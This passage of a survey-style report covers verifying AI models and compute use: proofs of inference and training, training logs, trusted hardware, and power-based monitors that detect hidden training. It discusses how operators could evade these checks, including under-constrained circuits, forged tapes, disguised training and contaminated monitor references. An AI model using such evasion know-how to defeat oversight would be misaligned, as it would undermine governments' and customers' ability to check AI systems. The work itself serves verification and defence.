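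That rate depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 takes about 3 minutes 45 seconds. Proving a single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, so a text of the maximum 1,024 tokens takes about a minute. The provider proves requests after answering them, so the clinic could read its letter at once and receive the proof later.

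Pogorelec (2026) reports the other overheads in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* specifies that the 72-fold figure is relative to prefill. Generation takes more time per token than prefill, so the overhead relative to a complete answer would probably be smaller.

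Proving an answer takes 72 times the GPU time of generating it, so proving every answer would leave Fernhill three or four of its 256 GPUs for serving. Proving a random 1% of answers would add about 72% to its GPU time and, by the formula for random checks, give about a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affected 300 answers. Fernhill would have to commit to its answers before the sample was drawn, and the clinics would have to resend the chosen prompts if Fernhill had already deleted them.

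| Method | What the verifier needs besides the prompt and answer | What counts as a match | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The weights and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Activations within a tolerance | A forward pass over the finished text |
| Cankaya's re-execution | The weights and a record of the set-up and batch sizes | Every bit | A rerun under the recorded conditions |
| FlashProve | The provider's commitment and a proof | A valid proof | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of inference |

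Fernhill's choice depends mostly on whether it trusts the laboratory with its weights. If it does, the first two methods require much less computation. Only the proof lets the clinics check answers themselves without a copy of the model. However, FlashProve requires the provider to publish the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, and either to choose the most probable token each time or to fix the seed.

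At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen, who works on such proofs, said the gap between proving and inference had been closing over the previous two years. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve's results support that view, but the remaining gap, a factor of about 70, is too large for most commercial services to prove every answer.

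### Proofs about the wrong computation

A valid proof can cover a different version of the model from the one the clinic used. Ordinary servers run models in floating point, but these systems produce proofs about a version that uses whole numbers. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of a 1.1-billion-weight model at 334,705 places in a test text. The versions had the same most probable next token about 85% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, the two versions would produce the same ten-token phrase about one time in five.

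The whole-number version can also be much worse than the original. In Lim and Yong's early experiments, the software kept only 12 bits for the values passed between layers, and the model wrote nonsense. Keeping about 24 bits fixed this. A proof for the broken version would still have been valid, because it would have shown only that the broken model produced the nonsense.

FlashProve also proves a whole-number version, which its developers made from a public copy of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. Fernhill could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number model and asking the laboratory to evaluate that one. If it served the floating-point model and used the whole-number model only for proofs, a valid proof would be no evidence that the floating-point run had taken place. *FlashProve-Next* proposes to prove floating-point inference within a certified tolerance. The proved computation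 would then be closer to the one Fernhill serves, but somebody would again have to decide how large a difference to accept.

Mistakes in the equations themselves are a separate danger. Cryptographers call the full set of equations a circuit. Suppose a model has to divide x by 4 and round down. The circuit can express this as

x = 4y + r,

where y is the result and r is the remainder. For x = 14, the correct values are y = 3 and r = 2. But y = 0 and r = 14 also satisfy the equation. The circuit therefore has to require that r is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If its programmer forgets that condition, a dishonest provider can replace the result with zero and still produce a valid proof. Testing the system on honest runs wouldn't reveal the error, because an honest prover always uses the correct remainder.

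Lim and Yong acknowledge a milder problem of this kind. Their circuit accepts a range of approximate results for a step that rescales activations, and they haven't proved that every result in the range leads to the same tokens. Also, whoever generated the cryptographic parameters for their tests might be able to forge proofs, so a real service would need parameters from a procedure that outsiders can trust. FlashProve avoids this requirement by building its proofs from hash functions.

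To reduce the risk of mistakes, FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean that the protocol is sound and complete and that it hides the weights. They also released two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. People still have to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the right claim. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the proof that the weights stay hidden doesn't yet cover batches, which FlashProve relies on for its speed.

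FlashProve's prover has no formal proof of correctness. An error in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could make honest answers fail verification, or it could leak information about the weights. Clinics would care more about the verifier, and Fernhill would have good reason to worry about both.

### What a proven identity leaves open

If Fernhill serves the whole-number model, the circuit is correct and every proof passes, then the clinics know that each answer came from the weights in Fernhill's commitment. But a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it, so the laboratory still has to confirm that the commitment matches the model it evaluated, including the adapter.

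The assistant's behavior also depends on any instructions Fernhill adds to a clinic's prompt before the model receives it. If the laboratory tested the model with an instruction never to recommend a dose and Fernhill later removed that instruction, the weights and the proofs would still be correct. So the identity claim has to cover the instructions too. Fernhill could commit to them and prove that the model received them together with the clinic's text.

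A proof that fixes both the seed and the rule for choosing tokens could also have exposed the wrong token choices in two of the three faults that Anthropic described in 2025. But no such proof can detect a mistake by the evaluated model itself, or a backdoor that the laboratory missed.

Even a careful evaluation leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory read 2,000 letters and found none that gave dangerous advice. If a fraction q of letters were dangerous, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for q = 0.15%. With 95% confidence, the laboratory can rule out only rates above about 0.15%. If Fernhill's clinics request 10,000 letters a day, up to about 15 could be dangerous without contradicting the evaluation. The number could be higher if the clinics' requests differ from the laboratory's.

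## Showing that a training run happened as declared

Checking one letter requires the prompt, the answer and the model, but checking Fernhill's training claim requires evidence about every step between the base model and the finished one. Each step starts from the state the previous step left, so a verifier can't judge step 5,000 without knowing the correct state after step 4,999. That state includes the optimiser's running averages, which aren't part of the finished model, and an error in them affects the weights only at later steps.

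The evidence can also be huge. For a model with 7 billion weights, a complete training state takes up roughly 100 GB, so saving one after each of 10,000 steps would require a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Fernhill could store far less data because it trained only an adapter. But its training batches contain patients' letters, which it can't simply hand to a verifier.

### Proof of learning and proof of training data

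*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer record the batches and save periodic copies of the weights as evidence of the training run. A verifier then repeats selected stretches of training and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. The scheme aims only to make forging a record take at least as much computation as honest training.

Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that someone who had the finished weights could forge a record that passed the check, using less computation than the original training. A follow-up, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), argued that the scheme was weaker than people had believed.

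One difficulty is deciding how closely a rerun must match the record. Rounding forces the verifier to tolerate some difference, and many replay schemes measure it as a single distance. Suppose a rerun produces 10,000 numbers that each differ from the record by 0.001. The Euclidean distance between the rerun and the record is then 0.1. If one number is off by 0.05 instead, the distance rises only to 0.112, so a threshold of 0.12 would accept the rerun even though that number is fifty times further off than the others.

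*OVIG* therefore compares the whole distribution of differences. It also compares gradients instead of weights, because the optimiser can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. Its developers measured how much honest runs differ across ten GPUs and set the limits accordingly. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed with knowledge of the limits, and the system rejected at most 1.1% of honest work. In one test, it saved a state every 2,000 steps and added 14.3% to the total computation. It has two gaps that matter for Fernhill: it doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's saved averages, and the committee that reruns the training has to see the data.

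In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different kind of evidence, called proof of training data. A language model is briefly better at predicting examples it has just trained on, so a verifier can test whether each saved state shows this improvement on the batches that supposedly came just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses* that this test is poor at detecting additions, because a model that also trained on undeclared data still shows the improvement on the declared data.

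### A chain of records

Liu and Sharma's own system makes the trainer produce the evidence during the run, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat any training. A program running beside the training code writes a log, which they call a tape. Its opening record fixes a random number for this run, the hash of the starting state, and the hash of the compiled code that performs one training step. The program then handles each step as follows:

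1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state, and hashes of the batch.
2. The training step runs, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. The program combines these records with a secret to draw a random number, which selects the step for checking with a probability of 1%.
4. If the draw selects the step, the program restores the earlier state, runs the committed code again and compares the results.
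5. It signs the record together with the hash of the previous one, then replaces its signing key with a new one.

The trainer has to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will check that step. Replacing the signing key each time protects earlier records, because someone who steals the current key can't use it to sign new versions of them.

The verifier reads the tape from beginning to end, checking the signatures, the results of the reruns, and whether the fingerprints at the start of each step match those at the end of the previous one. Finally, it computes the fingerprint of the released weights and looks for it on the tape. One processor core is enough, and memory use stays constant however long the tape is.

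The code for a training step also has to be small. Otherwise Fernhill could hide letters in the code, and the model could learn from them even if no batch contained them. The system therefore measures the compiled code's size.

### Fingerprints of the weights and the data

Hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so the program first shrinks them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes only the product. Take a row of three weights and a single column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The product is

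r = (w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃) / 3.

Changing any one weight changes r, so a forger who wants r to stay the same has to change at least two weights in the right proportion, for example by raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1. More generally, Liu and Sharma prove that if the random matrix has l columns, any change to a row that leaves the product unchanged must, with probability 1, alter at least l + 1 weights. With 41 columns, a forger would have to change at least 42 of the 4,096 weights in a row.

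The optimiser's state gets a different hash, computed in T rounds with fresh random numbers in each. Two different states produce the same result in any one round with probability at most 1/2, so they match in all T rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵀ.

For the data, the program stores one secure hash of the whole batch and a simpler hash for every run of L consecutive tokens. The simpler hash treats the tokens d₁ to d_L as digits of a number:

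(d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L) mod p,

where a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. With a = 10 and L = 2, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 31 and 14. Anyone who has a text can compute these numbers and search the tape for them. A clinic that refused Fernhill permission could search for its own letters without seeing anybody else's.

This search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrased letter. It also puts patients' privacy at risk, because anyone who can guess a passage from a patient's letter can test the guess in the same way. Fernhill would therefore have good reason to limit who can read the tape.

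### What the soundness theorem covers

Liu and Sharma prove that the verifier always accepts an honest tape. It accepts a tape with at least k false steps with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is an upper bound on the chance that one false step escapes detection. Training on an undeclared batch would normally change the optimiser's state, which a rerun compares in full. If each step has a 1% chance of being rerun, ε for such false steps is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which gives the same formula as other random checks. The verifier would then reject a tape with 500 such steps with a probability of 99.3%.

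The theorem is much weaker against a false step that changes only the weights and leaves the fingerprint intact. The rerun then has to find the change by comparing one weight chosen at random. If the change affects G of the model's N weights, the bound becomes

ε = 1 − 0.01 × G/N.

With G = 42 and N = 2.02 billion, the guaranteed chance of detecting each false step is about one in five billion. Liu and Sharma's experiments are more reassuring. They optimised a model with 100 million weights to change its behaviour without changing the fingerprint, and the fingerprint detected all the changes they report. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a small model and doesn't rule out a better attack.

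The theorem depends on several assumptions besides secure hashes and signatures. The verifier must allow only one attempt per random number and count an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a trainer could keep restarting until the draws missed the false steps. The program must ensure that nobody changes the weights between steps. The proof about the weight fingerprints assumes arithmetic without rounding.

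### The program that nobody may forge

All of this happens on the trainer's own machines. If Fernhill could extract the signing key, it could invent a complete tape and sign every record. Liu and Sharma try to prevent this by putting the key and the signing functions in an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter. They assume the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code for other uses, or modify it without breaking the tape.

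This is a strong assumption about software in the hands of the party under suspicion. Hardware attestation at least keeps its key inside a chip. Liu and Sharma call their choice an engineering trade-off. Their formal argument uses a cryptographically secure alternative, a virtual machine that proves it ran a program correctly. They also gave the software to a coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a tape, which it hadn't managed after eight hours. They acknowledge this wasn't a full professional audit, and a company with a lot at stake could spend months on the problem.

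The benefit is low overhead. For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The program copies the optimiser's state to ordinary memory in the background and waits for the copy only when it has to check a step. It recovers the earlier weights by subtracting the latest update, so it doesn't need to keep a second copy of the weights.

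Liu and Sharma built the system mainly for research, and they run a public leaderboard of certified training runs. The obfuscated program seems adequate there, because the reward for cheating is small. For a legal compute limit or an international agreement, the verifier would need something harder to forge.

### Rerunning selected blocks in protected hardware

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, relies instead on a trusted execution environment, a protected processor at the cloud provider. It is designed for customers who pay the provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The training runs on ordinary GPUs. Afterwards, the customer chooses parts of the run, and the protected processor repeats them and reports whether they match the record, without the weights leaving the provider.

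Even one full training step of a large model may not fit in the protected memory, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks by both layer and step. A block might cover layers 9 to 12 during steps 17 to 24. The provider records the activations passed forward and the gradients passed backward into and out of each block, along with the weights and optimiser state at the block's start and end. It sends hashes of these records to the customer during training. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the whole run is correct if every block is correct.

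Larger blocks need fewer records but take longer to check. For a 14-billion-parameter model, blocks of two layers and four steps added 28% to the training time and took 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 examples. Blocks of four layers and sixteen steps added 11% and took 179 GB. Checking one block took 30 seconds at the smaller size and 122 seconds at the larger.

How many blocks the customer has to check depends on the kind of cheating. The developers calculated these probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

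| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Only one block in eight receives the data directly, so a customer who is worried about the data can cover most of those blocks with a small number of checks. The provider must not learn which blocks the customer favors before it has committed to its records. The developers recommend waiting until training is over to run the checks, because even the pattern of earlier checks could reveal the preference.

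In the developers' tests, harmful changes to the weights were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between the processor and the GPUs, so a threshold could separate them. AFTUNE still depends on the protected hardware, so the attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors apply to it too. But breaking the enclave would help a dishonest provider less than breaking the signing program in Liu and Sharma's system, because with AFTUNE the customer can keep the hashes and repeat the check later on other hardware.

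### When the participants don't trust each other

Some developers want to train a model on machines that belong to many people. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies such a run, in which each worker holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to workers with the next layers. One bad worker can ruin the model, and the damage may become visible only several layers later.

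SENTINEL places trusted machines between the groups of layers. They don't repeat the work. Instead, each keeps a running average of the results that pass through it:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)hₜ,

where hₜ is the average result from the workers at step t and β is 0.9 for activations. The machine measures how far each worker's result is from the previous average, using four kinds of distance. If a distance is unusual compared with recent honest work, the worker gets a warning. Five warnings lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps cancel one warning, so an occasional odd batch doesn't exclude an honest worker.

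Dolatabadi and colleagues tested runs with up to 256 workers and models with up to 4 billion weights. In the 4-billion-weight run with 176 workers, 95% of SENTINEL's bans were justified, and it caught 69% of the bad workers. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 in a run without attacks. In tests on a smaller model, SENTINEL completely missed some kinds of gradient manipulation, which raised the loss from 3.82 to as much as 3.99. A theorem shows that, under simplified conditions, the less a worker's results deviate, the less harm that worker can do to the training.

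This protects an organiser against sabotage, but it does little to verify Fernhill's training claim. SENTINEL assumes an honest organiser, an honest majority of workers in each group, and honest workers on the first and last layers. A run on forbidden letters would still produce consistent activations. Fernhill also rents all its GPUs from one operator, so a dishonest operator would control every worker.

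### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would make both the obfuscated program and the protected processor unnecessary. But proving a training step takes more work than proving that a model produced an answer, because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the optimiser's update as well as the forward pass. A training run also has thousands of steps to prove.

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), lets the trainer add training steps without fixing their number in advance. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

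Training only an adapter leaves less to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced proofs for fine-tuning language models with LoRA, including models with billions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) added proofs about the data. Before training, the trainer commits to a dataset that records each example's source and licence. Each step's proof then shows that the batch came from this dataset and that the trainer computed the update correctly. The system combines the step proofs into one proof of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

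The proof can also enforce quotas. Let eₜ be a list with a 1 for each example used in step t and a 0 for the rest, and let M be a table that assigns examples to groups. The rule

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

limits how often the trainer draws from each group during one pass through the data. Fernhill could prove that no clinic supplied more than 500 of the letters it used, without revealing which letters they were.

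Proving one step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours, though several machines can share the work. The whole-number arithmetic raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 2 to 3%. The extra time and small loss in quality seem manageable for a company like Fernhill. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, since *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

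*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that the finished model is near the optimum for its dataset, instead of proving the training steps. This makes sense for simple models with one best solution, but a large language model has no such solution.

Liang and colleagues give a method for proving how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. By adding up separate measurements of the main operations, they estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. These measurements used a dedicated GPU, and the same job ran up to 70 times slower when other tenants were active,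 so Fernhill would have to reserve machines for proving.

Such a proof could show that Fernhill's adapter improved the model on medical letters, but not where the improvement came from. The proof would be just as valid if Fernhill had bought the adapter or trained it on stolen letters.

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of the largest models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that scale isn't a fundamental barrier. They point out that governments increasingly use total training compute to decide which models need special rules, but have to rely on what developers report. Liu and Sharma describe their proposal as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

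By a rough calculation, ordinary hardware would be too slow to prove a full training run. If proving training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve's proofs of inference, proving a three-month run on the machines that trained the model would take 18 years. Proving a random 1% of the steps would take about two months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively ranks re-execution in isolated facilities first and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. Both options would use random sampling.

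### Was any other data used?

A verifier can confirm that Fernhill used a particular letter by checking the one training step whose batch contained it. Confirming that Fernhill used no other letters requires an account of the whole run. The account has to continue without a gap from weights the verifier knows to the released weights, so that there is no point at which Fernhill could have trained on other data.

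| Method | Shows that the declared data was used | Shows that no other data was used | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Statistical evidence | No | The model's memory of recent batches |
| *OVIG* | Yes, by sampling | Yes, by sampling | Most of the auditing committee |
| Liu and Sharma | Yes, by sampling | Yes, by sampling | The obfuscated program |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | Yes, by sampling | Yes, by sampling | The protected processor |
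| Dolatabadi and colleagues | No | No | The machines between layers and most workers |
| Akgül and colleagues | Yes, for every step | Yes, for every step | The proof system |
| Liang and colleagues | No | No | The proof system |

In the earlier example, Fernhill secretly trained for an extra night on letters from the clinic that refused permission. If that night lasted 500 steps, Fernhill would have three options under Liu and Sharma's system. If it recorded the extra steps honestly, the clinic could find its letters on the tape. If it left them out, the released weights wouldn't match any record. If it recorded them with false batches, the random checks would have a 99.3% chance of catching it.

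Any method that checks only a sample of training steps can still miss a small addition to the training data. The AFTUNE paper considers an earlier experiment that used 1,401 poisoned examples. In batches of 16, these examples affect at least 22 groups of four steps, and checking 10% of the groups has a 90% chance of finding at least one affected group. In batches of 64, the same examples could fit into 6 groups, and the chance drops to 47%. Large clusters tend to use large batches, so the same sampling rate gives less protection as training grows. Only checking every step, as Akgül and colleagues' proof does, avoids this problem.

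Even a complete account of Fernhill's training run starts with the base model. If that model's developer had already trained it on the clinic's letters, the finished model might reproduce them even if every later record is correct. The same could happen if Fernhill's declared dataset contains text from another model trained on the letters. Fernhill should therefore claim only that it used no undeclared data after the base model, and describe separately how it produced any synthetic text.

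A verified chain is similarly limited as evidence that Fernhill stayed within the compute limit. It shows how many steps led to the released weights and how many tokens each step processed, which is enough to estimate the computation for that run with the usual formula. But Fernhill may have trained twenty adapters and released the best one. The other nineteen runs would not appear in this chain, and finding them would require evidence about the machines rather than the model.

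## Telling training from inference on the same machines

Those other nineteen adapters would have been trained on the same GPUs that serve Fernhill's clinics. To find such runs, a verifier has to tell training from inference on machines that may legitimately do both.

### How operators mix the two

The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses some of the same machines for inference and training, according to its 2025 description of its inference service, which is reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. All the service's machines answer users during the busy daytime hours. At night, when demand falls, DeepSeek moves some of them to research and training. A verifier therefore can't permanently classify each machine in such a cluster as a training machine or a serving machine.

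Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, mixes customers more closely. It trains only LoRA adapters, on base models that Thinking Machines lists at 1 billion to over 1 trillion weights. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that repeat one cycle of forward passes, backward passes and optimiser updates. Each cycle takes about ten seconds and can train several adapters, often for different users. A power sensor on such a pool would register continuous training whether all ten customers had declared their adapters or only nine had.

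Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in one job. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* lists separate commands for generating text, computing gradients and updating the weights, and a reinforcement learning program uses all three. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6. Generation is then a quarter of the arithmetic if the program trains on every answer, and 77% if it trains on one answer in ten. Its share of GPU time can be even higher, because generation spends much of its time reading weights from memory. A verifier who inspected Fernhill's GPUs at a random moment during such a job could easily find them generating letters, as they do for the clinics.

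### What differs physically

Training involves more arithmetic, memory traffic and communication than inference, and each affects how much power the machines draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that training on a given number of tokens needs about three times as much energy as running the model on them, because of the backward pass. This comparison helps only if the verifier knows how many tokens the GPUs processed.

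The optimiser's update has a clearer effect, a brief drop in power. The update reads and rewrites large amounts of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip spends most of that time waiting for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update was the most distinctive sign of training in the current drawn by a single GPU.

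When many GPUs train together, they stop computing at every step to exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model, adapted from earlier work on power grids, in which power consumption falls by about 30% during each exchange and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Serving usually has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the server changes the batch at every step.

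Little of this is visible from outside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that gradients travel over a cluster's internal network and that the cluster's outside traffic is modest and irregular. A site with 10,000 H100 GPUs draws about 10 megawatts, but so do other industrial users. The verifier therefore needs sensors inside the data centre, such as power meters or the network taps covered in the next section.

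### Classifiers that look for training

Two of these studies trained classifiers on labelled recordings of training, inference and other work. Kimpson and colleagues instead built a detector for the one-second rhythm.

| Study | What it measures | Result on undisguised work | Result on the hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters inside the chip, once a second | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
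| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's supply cables, 10 million times a second | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule for the optimiser's dip |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre, 20 times a second | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% of five-minute windows detected, but at least 87% of day-long runs |

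Who could have altered the readings matters as much as their accuracy. The cloud operator can use the chip's counters to check a tenant like Fernhill, but an outside verifier who distrusts the operator can't rely on them, because the operator's software reports the values. Rahman and Tajdari say such a verifier would need hardware that protects and signs the readings. The verifier can own Gargiulo and Kulp's probes, but somebody has to attach one to each GPU and guard it.

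A meter on the building's supply is much simpler to install. It has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would cancel a rhythm that repeats every second. The rhythm also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest GPU and one overheated chip can slow the entire run. Tests for a fixed frequency failed once the rhythm drifted, so Kimpson and colleagues use a method that follows a gradually changing frequency through the recording.

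Such a meter would reveal little about Fernhill, which rents an eighth of the cluster. If another tenant openly trains a model, the meter detects the periodic power use from that training, and the verifier can't easily tell which tenant it comes from. Permitted work can also be periodic, for example when a server processes a large file of prompts in equal batches. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand on the electricity grid could flatten the signal, and the verifier would then have to move the meter closer to the chips. None of this has been tested at a real multi-GPU site, since the data came from a simulation.

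Even when hiding training worked in these studies, it slowed training or required more computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28–69%. The disguise that best evaded the facility meter needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss, although Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a model with only 30 million weights. This overhead should deter a company that wants to save money more than a state that wants a secret model.

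### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

A classifier can also fail on permitted work that its examples didn't include. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same type of GPU. One labelled every recording of prefill, the phase of inference that processes the prompt, as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill recordings this way but completely missed one disguised training run.

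Kimpson's monitor, published in November 2026, needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a GPU will do, the verifier records the GPU's current while it runs, and the monitor raises an alarm if the current doesn't look like that of the declared work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU and summarised each five-second window with 25 numbers, such as how strongly the current varied at different frequencies. The monitor learned from windows of prefill, text generation and idle time. It repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers at random and splits the windows at a random value of that number. An unusual window is separated from the others after only a few splits, so it gets a high score.

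The threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a separate set of permitted recordings exceed. An alarm requires three of five consecutive windows, which start a second apart, to exceed the threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including five kinds of disguised training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active.

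The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 29 minutes of text generation, though the test was too short to rule out a rate of up to about 6 false alarms an hour. A low false-alarm rate matters more on a large cluster, as a later section explains.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared but ordinary scientific calculations. It also flagged every window of a run that computed training updates but discarded them, leaving the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation rather than a verdict.

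### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson tested a reference that included text generation but omitted idle time. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so inspectors who made this mistake would notice it immediately.

The monitor did much worse when Kimpson fitted it to text generation alone but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle time scored as so unusual that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of training. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on text generation or idle time, so its output was the same as it would have been on a machine that did no training.

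Training during the reference recording can also leave the monitor unable to detect training, with no sign that it has failed, and a small amount can be enough. An operator who plans to cheat has a strong reason to interfere with the recording, so the verifier has to supervise it. The recording should also cover several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

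If a monitor flags nothing, inspectors can test it by running known training. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the one with the wrong threshold flagged 0.17%. The test can be falsely reassuring if the known training is too easy to recognise. One contaminated monitor flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed a hidden run.

On a shared cluster, the reference would have to include every tenant's permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out, the monitor flagged all the prefill work. The experiment used one small model, with about a fortieth as many weights as Fernhill's, and disguises that didn't adapt to the monitor. The experiment is strong evidence that the method can work on a GPU with a short list of permitted jobs, but much weaker evidence that it can work on a cloud where tenants run whatever they like.

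### How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Recognising a pattern doesn't reveal how much computation took place, which is what a compute limit restricts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden work that an energy reading can't exclude. They start from a simple sum:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead.

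An energy meter measures only the total energy used. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls.

On an A100 GPU, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A verifier who doesn't know the true figure has to accept any total consistent with 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the operations actually used 1.10, that leaves 1.09 picojoules unaccounted for per operation. The hidden operation that used the least energy took about 0.51, so each declared operation could hide about two others. Uncertainty about the overhead allows more hidden operations. But the hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so a GPU fully busy with declared work can't hide anything.

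The worst case occurs when declared work uses about 42% of the GPU's capacity. The meter then could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity, or about 28 hours of full-speed 16-bit work in one day. Hidden work could exceed full capacity because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and 8-bit operations could run twice as fast.

Each further check or assumption removes part of this uncertainty:

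| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the row above | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The true energy of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much as the two real language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
| That the GPU was active throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

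Running the declared work again reduces the unexplained energy from 1.09 picojoules per operation to an assumed 0.05, which allows for differences between the two parties' hardware. The next step assumes that hidden work consists of useful operations. Operations in the real layers took at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much as the least energy-intensive operations in the experiment, which computed nothing useful. The same spare energy could therefore power only a fifth as many hidden operations. The final step narrows the uncertainty about overhead from 41 to 31 watts. The meter could then still miss hidden work equal to 0.059 of full-speed operation, or about 85 minutes a day.

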